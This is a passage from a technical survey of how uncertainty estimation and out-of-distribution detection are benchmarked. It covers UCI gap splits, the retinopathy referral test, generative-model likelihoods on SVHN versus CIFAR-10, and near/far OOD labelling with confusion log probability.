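A random test set comes from the same regions of the input space as the training set, so a model can score well without becoming less certain where it has no data. In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) built a version of the UCI test that evaluates models in a gap in the training data. They sort the rows by one input, use the middle third as the test set, and train on the two outer thirds. They make one of these "gap splits" for every input, so Boston has 13 and energy has eight.

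They focused mainly on mean-field variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian neural network by giving each weight its own independent Gaussian. They noted that it did well on the standard UCI splits but poorly on tasks where a system must choose what to try next, which depend on estimating where its predictions are unreliable.

There is a mathematical reason to expect trouble. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Fix the first-layer weights and make the output weights wᵢ independent. The variance of the output at x is then

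Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b],

where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, a linear function of x, and b is the output bias. Each squared term is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex too. A convex function can't be higher between two points than it is at both of them. So if the model is confident at two clusters of data, it has to be confident everywhere on the line between them, whatever the data there would have shown.

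The proof requires fixed first-layer weights, but Foong and colleagues found the same convex shape in a one-dimensional example where all the weights were uncertain. They explain more intuitively that, to be uncertain in the gap and still fit both clusters, the sampled networks must bend in different places, and when one weight changes, others must change to compensate. Weights sampled independently can't compensate for one another in this way. On a similar example, HMC, the nearly exact method, did become less certain in the gap, so the problem came from the approximation, not the network.

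On the real tables, Foong and colleagues compared mean-field inference with conventional training and with two alternatives. Full-covariance variational inference drops the assumption that the weights are independent. The linearised Laplace approximation trains a network in the usual way, measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values, and treats the network as a linear function of its weights near that point. These are the log-likelihoods with one hidden layer:

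| Method | Energy, random splits | Energy, gap splits | Naval, random splits | Naval, gap splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional training (ReLU) | −1.02 | −67.81 | 5.75 | −885.51 |
| Mean-field inference (ReLU) | −0.75 | −42.43 | 6.04 | −1,961.52 |
| Linearised Laplace (tanh) | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 |
| Full-covariance inference (tanh) | −1.76 | −9.22 | 3.37 | 2.18 |

If the mean-field model's σ was about the same in the gap as elsewhere, a log-likelihood of −1,961 means that its typical error there was about 60 times σ. On random splits of the same dataset, the same method had looked better than conventional training.

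Foong and colleagues conclude that linearised Laplace is the only method that does well on random splits without failing catastrophically on gap splits. That is fair as a comparison, but its score of −15.66 on naval still corresponds to typical errors of six or seven σ, which few people would call well calibrated. Full-covariance inference does much better on naval but poorly on the random splits. The table also mixes two kinds of hidden unit, because Laplace had problems with ReLU. With the smoother tanh units, mean-field inference scores −385 on naval, which is less extreme but still very poor.

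The failures come from two of the nine datasets, energy and naval. Foong and colleagues show that without these two, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace perform about equally well on the gap splits. The energy figure is also unstable. It averages −42 with a standard error of 24, which suggests that a few of the eight splits account for most of it.

*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) explains why many gaps are harmless. If an input doesn't help predict the target, removing the data points in its middle third loses nothing important, and a good model need not become less certain there. The paper therefore cuts gaps only in inputs that correlate strongly with the target, such as the amount of cement in the concrete table. Foong and colleagues cut a gap in every input, so their tests include both informative and uninformative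 ones.

*Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) reran five of the gap tables and again found that conventional training and variational inference failed completely on naval. Its proposed method, which makes uncertainty grow with distance from the data, helped a lot on naval but not much on the other four.

The problem may lie in mean-field inference itself or only in its use with shallow networks. In his thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar argues that independent weights restrict a deep network far less than a shallow one, because the layers combine to produce complicated predictions. In his example, a one-layer network shows little extra uncertainty between clusters, while a three-layer one shows a good deal, though less than HMC. If he is right, the standard protocol tests mean-field inference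 on the kind of network that suits it least. But Foong and colleagues also tried two hidden layers, and the naval scores were still −206 with tanh units and −1,119 with ReLU. Two layers weren't enough on that dataset, and these tables don't show whether three would be.

### The retinopathy test

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark from a medical task, intended to replace UCI or at least end its dominance. The task is to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A model predicts from a photograph of a retina whether the disease threatens the patient's sight, and refers its least certain cases to a doctor. If its uncertainty is informative, the referred cases should be the ones it would have got wrong, and its score on the rest should go up.

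The data come from a public competition, with 35,126 training images and 53,576 test images, which Filos and colleagues scaled to 512 by 512 pixels. Specialists had graded each image from 0 to 4. The benchmark counts grades 2 and above as sight-threatening, and about 19% of the images have these grades. Filos and colleagues trained each method nine times, using a network with about 2.5 million parameters. A second test uses images of a different population, taken in India with different equipment.

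The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. This is the same measure used in OOD detection, applied here to an ordinary diagnosis.

| Method | No referral | Half referred | India, no referral | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random referral | 82.0 | 81.8 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| Single conventional network | 82.0 | 84.9 | 73.8 | 76.3 |
| Mean-field inference | 82.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 77.8 |
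| Deep ensemble | 81.8 | 87.2 | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| MC dropout | 82.1 | 87.8 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 82.5 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 82.3 |

The first column is the benchmark's best feature because it shows that all the methods diagnose about equally well without referral. The differences in the second column must therefore come from which patients each method referred. On UCI, a single log-likelihood combines accuracy and uncertainty, and a reader has to separate them afterwards.

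How clearly the benchmark separates dropout from mean-field inference depends on the metric and the dataset. On the original data, the gap is 1.2 points and each figure has a standard error of 1.1, so the gap could easily be chance. Accuracy separates them more clearly, at 91.3% against 88.1% with half the patients referred. On the Indian images, the AUROC gap is 2.1 points with standard errors of 0.3 or less, which is convincing.

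The uncertainty score here is the entropy of the average prediction. With two classes, it depends only on how close the average probability is to 50%. Methods with better average probabilities therefore do better on the test, but it can't show whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Filos and colleagues argue from these results that UCI ranks methods wrongly. They take the UCI ranking from *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (Bui, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016), which ranked many methods by log-likelihood on each split of each dataset and then averaged the ranks. Mean-field inference had an average rank of 7.5 (lower is better), HMC had 8.8, and dropout was second to last with 12.1. On the retinopathy task, however, dropout beats mean-field inference. If both rankings are sound, success on UCI is a poor guide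 to success on a realistic problem.

The UCI ranking by Bui and colleagues is the weak part of the comparison with the retinopathy benchmark, because the UCI results reported by Filos and colleagues contradict it. In those results, mean-field inference has a worse log-likelihood than dropout on seven of the nine datasets and a worse one than deep ensembles on eight. These results put the three methods in much the same order as the retinopathy results do.

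Tuning explains part of the discrepancy. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, Bui and colleagues used the timed setting, so their dropout networks had trained for only 40 epochs. But the dropout column printed by Filos and colleagues comes from the timed setting too, and dropout wins there anyway. So the mean-field results must also differ, and they do, by a lot:

| Table | Dropout, 40 epochs | Dropout, tuned | Mean-field, as printed by Filos and colleagues | Mean-field, as run by Foong and colleagues |
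|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.46 | −2.40 | −2.58 | −2.55 |
| Concrete | −3.04 | −2.93 | −5.08 | −3.08 |
| Energy | −1.99 | −1.21 | −1.05 | −0.75 |
| Kin8nm | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| Naval | 3.80 | 4.45 | −1.57 | 6.04 |
| Power plant | −2.80 | −2.80 | −7.54 | −2.82 |
| Protein | −2.89 | −2.87 | −3.67 | −2.91 |
| Wine | −0.93 | −0.93 | −3.15 | −0.96 |
| Yacht | −1.55 | −1.25 | −4.20 | −1.09 |

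Both mean-field columns are supposed to show the same method on the same data, but the results from Foong and colleagues are better on all nine tables. Filos and colleagues credit their column to Mukhoti and colleagues, whose paper has no mean-field results. The same figures appear in Farquhar's thesis, where he says they come from his own implementation.

Something was wrong with the predicted spread in that implementation of mean-field inference. On the power plant dataset it has the same RMSE as dropout, 4.02, so a constant σ would have given it a log-likelihood of about −2.81 instead of −7.54. In the results of Foong and colleagues, dropout trained for 40 epochs beats mean-field inference on five datasets and trails it on four, and tuned dropout beats it on six. Depending on whose runs one uses, mean-field inference is clearly behind dropout, about level with it, or, in the ranking by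 Bui and colleagues, well ahead.

The ranking of mean-field inference and dropout also depends on tuning in the retinopathy benchmark, which was supposed to correct UCI. Farquhar, who co-wrote the benchmark paper, later ran the task with networks of about 15 million parameters. Plain mean-field inference failed, with an AUROC of 62.6% when 30% of the patients were referred to a doctor, compared with 95.1% for dropout. With the ad hoc training tweaks common for large networks, mean-field inference reached 96.4% and beat dropout at every referral rate he tried.

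The retinopathy benchmark is still informative. On a smaller version of the task, Farquhar tried a wide range of training settings, and plain mean-field inference barely improved on guessing with 82% of them. Someone choosing a method for a large network would want to know that, and would be unlikely to learn it from a network with 751 parameters. Filos and colleagues are also right that UCI doesn't penalise methods that can't scale. HMC ranks near the top of the neural-network methods on UCI, but nobody could run it on tens of thousands of large retinal photographs. These points support the criticism that UCI leaves out what matters at scale. They don't show that it misranks the methods it does test, because that would require a stable UCI ranking, which doesn't exist.

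### Regression errors and decisions

Farquhar argues for keeping some regression test because regression errors have no upper limit, and the naval gap splits illustrate this well. An error of 60σ has no equivalent when a classifier chooses among ten classes and every wrong choice is equally bad, although the classifier's NLL can also grow without limit. But on random splits of the same dataset, the mean-field model showed no sign of trouble. Farquhar's argument therefore supports gap splits, or other regression problems with a real shift between training and test data, better than it supports the standard UCI experiment.

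His thesis also suggests judging an approximation by how useful it is for decisions. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the scores in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*. They use UCI tables to compare metrics, where earlier researchers compared methods, and ask whether the model with the better NLL also leads to better decisions.

One of their decisions is whether to make a prediction or hand the case to an expert. Handing it over costs λ, and predicting costs the squared error (y − μ)². A user who trusts the model predicts when σ² is at most λ and abstains otherwise. Nobody designing a general benchmark knows λ, so one has to average over the possible values, giving some more weight than others. Suppose the weight is proportional to 1/λ², starting from some small minimum ε. The model abstains for values of λ below σ² and predicts for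 those above it, so the weighted cost is

∫ from ε to σ² of λ · (1/λ²) dλ + (y − μ)² · ∫ from σ² to ∞ of (1/λ²) dλ = log(σ²/ε) + (y − μ)²/σ².

Apart from a constant, this is twice the Gaussian NLL, so ranking models by NLL ranks them by how well they serve users with this spread of abstention costs. Half of the weight lies between ε and 2ε, where asking an expert is nearly free and the user hardly needs the model. Squared error corresponds to an infinite λ, where the user never abstains.

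Schneider and colleagues propose choosing the weights openly. For this decision, they centre them on a cost of about 10% of the target's variance. They tested ten regression models, from linear regression to deep ensembles, on five UCI tables, three of which (energy, power plant and wine) also appear in the 2015 set. They repeated five-fold cross-validation with 100 seeds. Each repeat tests every row exactly once, which avoids the uneven coverage of random splits. Most of the standard metrics ranked the models in an order that had little or no relation to how well the models served the decisions. The proposed metrics did much better, as expected, because Schneider and colleagues drew the test decisions from the same weights that define the metrics.

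A harder test involved a Belgian wind farm that sells its electricity a day ahead and loses money when its forecast is off. Schneider and colleagues trained the models on data from June to November 2024 and calculated how much the farm would have earned with each one in December. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median τ between the rankings by NLL and by earnings was −0.16, so the farm would have earned more with the model that had the better NLL in only about 42% of pairs. For the two proposed metrics, the median τ was 0.16, which corresponds to about 58% of pairs, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero for both.

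## Treating a second dataset as out-of-distribution

In the image benchmarks, an input counts as OOD if it comes from another dataset. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to inspect the images, but it is only a proxy for what researchers usually want to detect. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines OOD inputs in general as samples from any distribution other than the training distribution, which includes covariate shift. For its own work, the paper counts an input as OOD only if its true class is not among the trained ones, so covariate shift is excluded.

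SVHN is OOD for a CIFAR-10 model under both definitions because both the classes and the appearance of the images differ. CIFAR-10 images show a whole animal or vehicle in some setting, while SVHN images are tight crops around one digit, usually on a plain background. SVHN images also have less contrast and smoother surfaces. A detector could therefore separate the two datasets very well without having learned anything about the CIFAR-10 classes.

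### Hard cases

When TinyImageNet, a standard test set, is used as OOD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the benchmark counts all its images as OOD, even a photograph of a cat shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A detector that accepts the photograph gets a worse score, although "cat" is the right answer. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, point out that TinyImageNet shares several kinds of animal with CIFAR-10, including dogs, cats, frogs and birds.

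A blurred CIFAR-10 cat belongs to a training class but no longer looks like the training images, so it is OOD under the general definition and ID under the narrow one. Researchers have used both definitions. According to *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the 2020 method Generalized ODIN treated every covariate-shifted image as OOD, and later work reversed this because a good model should generalise to such images. A third option is failure detection, which counts a shifted image as ID only if the classifier gets it right. This suits the practical aim of catching mistakes, but it makes each image's ID or OOD label depend on the classifier, so two networks tested on the same blurred cats could be scored against different labels.

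Whether a picture is OOD depends on the task, so knowing its source dataset isn't enough to decide. Suppose a picture shows a truck parked in front of a house, with the house number visible behind it. The number is background for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but it is what a digit reader trained on SVHN has to read. Ahmed and Courville give a similar example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The picture is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes, but a model that recognises objects should still recognise the bed. In their view, wanting an object recogniser to be less certain in unusual surroundings amounts to wanting a biased one.

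### Full-spectrum evaluation

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) describes full-spectrum evaluation, in which the test images include ordinary ID images, covariate-shifted images of trained classes, and images of new classes. The detector should flag only the new classes, so a blurry image of a dog counts as ID if dogs are a trained class.

Adding the shifted images can change a result substantially. Suppose a detector gives OOD scores of 0.1 and 0.2 to two sharp images of cats, 0.6 and 0.7 to two images of house numbers, and 0.8 and 0.9 to two blurred images of cats. Without the blurred cats, it orders all four ID-OOD pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Adding them as ID images makes eight pairs, and the detector gets the four with a blurred cat wrong, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. The standard test couldn't reveal that the detector was measuring blur.

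*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors performed significantly worse when the test combined similar-looking OOD data with shifted ID images. It concluded that the detectors, which are meant to detect semantic shift, relied too heavily on covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* likewise found that all the detectors it examined responded to the artificial corruptions in ImageNet-C, a set of altered ImageNet photographs.

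I would be wrong to treat accepting shifted images as always desirable.

If fog or a dirty lens makes a classifier unreliable, its operator would want a warning whatever the object is. Full-spectrum evaluation suits a classifier that copes with the shift, but failure detection is more suitable when it may not.

### Detection from image statistics alone

Ahmed and Courville tested how well a detector can perform without recognising any objects. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, channel by channel, and flagged images with low likelihood. They measured performance by average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve. A random detector's average precision equals the share of OOD images in the test, so it is 50% for two sets of equal size and 10% when one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is used as the OOD data.

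| OOD images | Average precision of the pixel model |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.77% |
| iSUN (another set of scenes) | 99.21% |
| One CIFAR-10 class, left out of training | 11.17% |

The pixel model nearly solves four of the five cross-dataset tests and is close to chance on the held-out classes. It does badly on the fifth cross-dataset test, cropped LSUN, because most of those crops are patches of uniform colour and texture. They are easy to detect with a score based only on edge strength, which reaches about 87.5%.

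In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) traced the easy results partly to artefacts that resizing had left in the LSUN and TinyImageNet test images. Shrinking a photograph by dropping pixels, without averaging them, leaves jagged edges and speckle, which a detector can pick up whatever the photograph shows. The jump from 58% on cropped LSUN to nearly 100% on resized LSUN fits this explanation, but a resized image also shows a whole room where a crop may show only a patch of wall. Artefacts also can't be the only cause, because cropped TinyImageNet was almost as easy to detect as the resized version.

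SVHN needs no resizing, but compressed file size still separates it from CIFAR-10 quite well. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) losslessly compressed each image and used the file size as an OOD score, with larger files counting as more OOD. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.077. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a detector that flags small files would reach 0.923. That is slightly above three softmax results from older papers, which range from 0.899 to 0.918, even though the compressor was not trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison favors file size, because one has to know in advance that the OOD images will compress well. The same detector would accept random noise, which hardly compresses.

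### House numbers in a generative model of CIFAR-10

A generative model learns a probability density over whole images, without needing labels. Flagging inputs with low density as out-of-distribution is an old idea. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a high density, so this method would miss them.

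Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow turns an image into a vector of the same size through reversible steps, and training makes these vectors resemble Gaussian noise. Because the steps are reversible, the model can calculate the exact density of any image. The results are in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in the image. Lower results mean higher likelihood.

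| Glow trained on | Evaluated on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN comes to about 3,300 bits per image. When Serrà and colleagues used Glow's likelihood as a detector on this pair, the AUROC was 0.083, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

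Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. The whole SVHN histogram sat at higher likelihoods, so a few odd images weren't responsible for the gap. The gap existed throughout training, so stopping earlier wouldn't have helped, and averaging five models left it almost unchanged. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same gap.

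Training on SVHN and testing on CIFAR-10 gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, as expected. However, *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) reports a distribution mismatch that makes SVHN misleading for evaluating such models, so likelihoods on it need some care.

To explain the asymmetry, Nalisnick and colleagues looked at the means and variances of the pixels. Let p* be the distribution of CIFAR-10 and q that of SVHN, and assume that both have the same mean x₀, which is roughly true. Approximating the model's log density by a quadratic around x₀ gives

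E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)},

where Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and ∇² log p(x₀) describes how the log density curves at the mean. If the density falls away from the mean in every direction, the dataset with less variance gets the higher average.

A one-dimensional example shows why the effect runs only one way. A Gaussian fitted to data with mean 0 and variance 4 has log density −x²/8, apart from a constant. This averages −0.5 on the training data and −0.125 on data with the same mean and variance 1, so the narrower data get the higher likelihood. A Gaussian fitted to the narrower data has log density −x²/2, again apart from a constant. This averages −0.5 on those data and −2 on the wider data, so the out-of-distribution data correctly get the lower likelihood.

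For a restricted version of Glow, in which the transformation changes volume by the same factor for every image, the formula becomes

(1 / 2σ²) · [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²].

Here σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise, and the α's depend on the network's weights. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 measure how much more CIFAR-10's pixels vary than SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all positions. Squares can't be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model learns, apart from degenerate cases. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The argument also predicts that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood, and it did for both datasets.

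The formula covers only this restricted Glow, although ordinary Glow, PixelCNN and the autoencoder show the same effect. Nalisnick and colleagues also acknowledge that the quadratic approximation is crude.

### Rival explanations and remedies

Serrà and colleagues attribute high likelihoods to low image complexity. Across their 12 datasets, the correlation between an image's compressed size and its likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model was below −0.9. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks and found that its likelihood rose steadily. That experiment doesn't separate the effect of complexity from that of variance, because averaging noise reduces both.

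The paper's images of a single random colour better distinguish pixel variance from simplicity as explanations for high likelihood. The colours are spread evenly over the whole range, so each pixel varies more from image to image than in CIFAR-10. By the variance formula, these images should be less likely than CIFAR-10, but they got the highest likelihood of any dataset tested, at 0.25 bits per dimension against 2.21 for CIFAR-10 test images. The formula wasn't derived for the model that produced these figures, but the result suggests that pixel variance can't be the general explanation and that simplicity matters.

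Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's figure:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x), with both terms in bits per dimension.

A compressor implicitly gives an image the probability 2 to the power of minus its compressed length, so S compares a model of CIFAR-10 with a general model of images. Glow's results show why this comparison could help. The CIFAR-10 model needs 2.389 bits for SVHN images, which is fewer than the 3.464 it needs for CIFAR-10 images but more than the 2.057 that a model trained on SVHN needs.

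The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10's training images as the ID data. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN.

| OOD images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
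| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works on SVHN, the case that prompted it, but helps much less on CIFAR-100. The last row should be 0.5, because CIFAR-10 test images aren't OOD. Glow's 0.618 there suggests that part of its 0.736 on CIFAR-100 comes from distinguishing training images from unseen ones. The results also depend on the choice of compressor, although Serrà and colleagues call S parameter-free. With Glow, the SVHN result is 0.787 using PNG and 0.974 using JPEG2000.

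Ren and colleagues also use a ratio, but they replace the compressor with a second generative model. They assume that an image has a background part and a semantic part, independent of each other, and that the background dominates the likelihood. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model p on the ID data.
2. Train a background model p₀ on the same data after randomly replacing some of the pixel values, often 10% to 20% of them, which damages the objects more than the general statistics.
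3. Score each image by log p(x) − log p₀(x), and flag low values.

If both models describe the background equally well, it cancels out. This raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The settings for the second pair were chosen using grey versions of CIFAR-10 images as practice OOD data. These images are not OOD by the paper's own definition, because a grey image of a frog still belongs to the frog class.

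Their test on bacterial DNA is closer to a pure semantic shift. The trained classes were bacteria known before 2011, and the OOD classes were bacteria discovered after 2016. Each input was a sequence of 250 letters. Here the ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, which was still the best result. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.525, compared with 0.942 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST.

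*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines how the layers of a flow predict pixels. Each layer changes some of the pixels using a prediction made from the others, and likelihood is high when these predictions are accurate. In a checkerboard arrangement, a hidden pixel's neighbours are all visible, and copying their colour is usually a good guess on any image. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when half of the image was hidden instead, earlier layers encoded information about one half in the other, and later layers decoded it. Both methods also predict pixels accurately in images unlike the training data.

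"Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data" argues that a flow's architecture largely determines which unfamiliar images get a high density. A perfect fit to the training set would put all the density on the training images, but no useful model does that. Any imperfect fit leaves some density for other images, and many different ways of spreading it give the same training likelihood. Lack of capacity isn't the problem, because flows can tell two datasets apart when explicitly trained to do so. Narrowing the networks inside the layers, which makes copying harder, improved detection of MNIST by a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST.

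In a second paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) questioned whether in-distribution images should have the highest density. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it. They therefore proposed testing whether likelihoods are *typical*, so that unusually high values also count as suspicious. Serrà and colleagues tried a simple version of this test on single images with Glow. It reached 0.845 on SVHN but only 0.458 on CelebA, whose likelihoods are too close to those of CIFAR-10.

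Tests on SVHN can't distinguish between most of these explanations. SVHN images have low variance, compress well, and have pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours, so each explanation predicts the observed result. Several may be partly right.

The problem persists in newer models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, and proposed another corrected ratio. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), a flow's plain log-likelihood had a mean AUROC of 25.8% for detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs, again worse than guessing. Li and colleagues concluded in 2025 that flows and diffusion models still have fundamental limitations as OOD detectors.

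### Held-out classes

Ahmed and Courville call the cross-dataset benchmarks "ill-motivated". They accept that such tests may serve as a preliminary check or expose odd failures, and cite the SVHN result as an example. But a deployed detector should tolerate a different camera or more image compression, and react to a new kind of object. A wildlife app, for instance, should refer an unknown species to an expert and ignore the quality of the phone.

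One proposed test is to remove a class from CIFAR-10, train a classifier on the other nine, and see whether it flags the missing class. Repeating this for every class gives ten tests in which the source, resolution and collection method stay the same. The maximum softmax probability has an average precision of 34.9% across them, compared with 10% for chance, and ranges from 14% for automobiles to 49% for deer. Automobiles are probably hard because the classifier is still trained on trucks and can classify a car as a truck with high confidence.

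Training the network to predict an image's rotation as well as its class raised the average to 40.2%. Ahmed and Courville had expected a gain because the extra task encourages the network to learn about whole objects. Scores on subsets of ImageNet were closer to chance. With one of six spider species held out, the softmax baseline averaged 21.2%, while chance would give 16.7%.

Li and colleagues report a similar failure in a classifier trained on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from these classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. A classifier can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

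Held-out classes don't remove every shortcut. Ahmed and Courville note that ringneck snakes are usually photographed in someone's hands and race cars on race tracks, so a detector could flag the setting and ignore the animal or car. They recommend holding out each class in turn, partly so that one such coincidence doesn't decide the result. The design also leaves out covariate shift, so it can't show whether a detector would wrongly reject a blurred photo of a cat, though a full-spectrum test could.

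Cross-dataset tests are still in use. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tests a CIFAR-10 detector on SVHN, on 50 CIFAR-100 classes chosen to have no close counterpart in CIFAR-10, and on random noise. Ray labels SVHN "domain shift" and the CIFAR-100 classes "semantic shift", although house numbers also fall outside CIFAR-10's classes. Ray also trains the detector's last stage on 5,000 SVHN images as examples of OOD data, then tests it on the other 21,032. The detector has therefore been trained on house numbers before the test, while the deep ensemble in the same comparison has been trained only on CIFAR-10.

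## Near and far out-of-distribution sets

For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a photograph of a leopard is a harder test than one of an orange, because CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs but no fruit. Researchers call OOD data near if they resemble the training data and far if they don't, and often report a separate score for each. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, expect near-OOD inputs to be the more common problem in practice. For example, a system that detects diseases in medical images will often receive images of patients with an unusual combination of conditions, and much more rarely the output of a broken sensor.

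Researchers do not agree on what "resemble" means, though. It can mean that the classes are related, that the images look alike, that a classifier confuses the two sets, or that detectors do badly at telling them apart. These definitions give the same answer for many pairs of datasets but different answers for others, including some standard pairs.

### Confusion log probability

Winkens and colleagues wanted a number for similarity and found fault with two older ones. One compares how many classes the training and test data have, and ignores whether any of them look alike. The other measures distances between raw pixel values, which picks out little more than near-identical images. Their own measure, the confusion log probability (CLP), records how much a classifier mixes up the two datasets even after training on both. The calculation has four steps:

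1. Merge the ID and OOD training data and keep all the class labels. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that makes 110 classes.
2. Train N classifiers on the merged data. Winkens and colleagues used five.
3. For each held-out OOD image x, average the probability that the classifiers give to each class k: c_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_j p_j(k | x).
4. Add up the probabilities of the ID classes, average over the OOD images and take the logarithm:

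CLP = log [ (1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} Σ_{k in C_in} c_k(x) ],

where D is the set of held-out OOD images and C_in the set of ID classes. If the classifiers put 1% of their probability on ID classes, the CLP is −4.6. If they put 20% there, it is −1.6. Higher values mean nearer data. The measure also works for a single OOD class, such as leopards. It isn't symmetric, because the share of CIFAR-100 images mistaken for CIFAR-10 classes need not equal the share mistaken in the other direction.

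Calculating CLP requires labelled OOD images for training, so it can be done for a benchmark but not for the inputs that a deployed model will meet. The result also depends on the classifiers, since better ones would confuse fewer images. CLP is continuous, so someone has to choose the cutoff between near and far.

In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) chose the boundary of −6.5 by hand. They calculated a separate CLP for each ID class and reported the lowest and highest. The last column of the table shows the underlying probabilities multiplied by the number of ID classes, which gives limits for the total probability across all ID classes.

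| ID data | OOD data | Lowest and highest CLP | Label under the cut-off | Total probability on ID classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −4.80 to −3.53 | near | 8% to 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −7.25 to −6.27 | both | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −7.74 to −4.94 | both | 4% to 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | −9.08 to −7.52 | far | 1% to 5% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | −7.26 to −7.15 | far | 0.7% to 0.8% |

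CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the standard example of a far pair, has values on both sides of the cut-off, although Keshtmand and colleagues discuss it as far. The number of classes largely explains why SVHN seems much farther from CIFAR-100 than from CIFAR-10. Spreading the same total over 100 classes instead of ten lowers each class's CLP by log 10, or about 2.3. The totals in the last column do not indicate that SVHN is farther from CIFAR-100.

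Separate near and far scores can show differences that an average would hide, even if the boundary between near and far is rough. Keshtmand and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one without labels to tell individual images apart and the other as an ordinary classifier. With a Mahalanobis score, the network trained without labels did slightly better on SVHN, the far set (an AUROC of 0.908 against 0.891), and much worse on CIFAR-100, the near set (0.784 against 0.875).

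### How OpenOOD assigns the sets

Researchers who don't want to measure similarity themselves can take their labels from OpenOOD, as Park and colleagues did in 2026. These are the assignments in *OpenOOD v1.5*:

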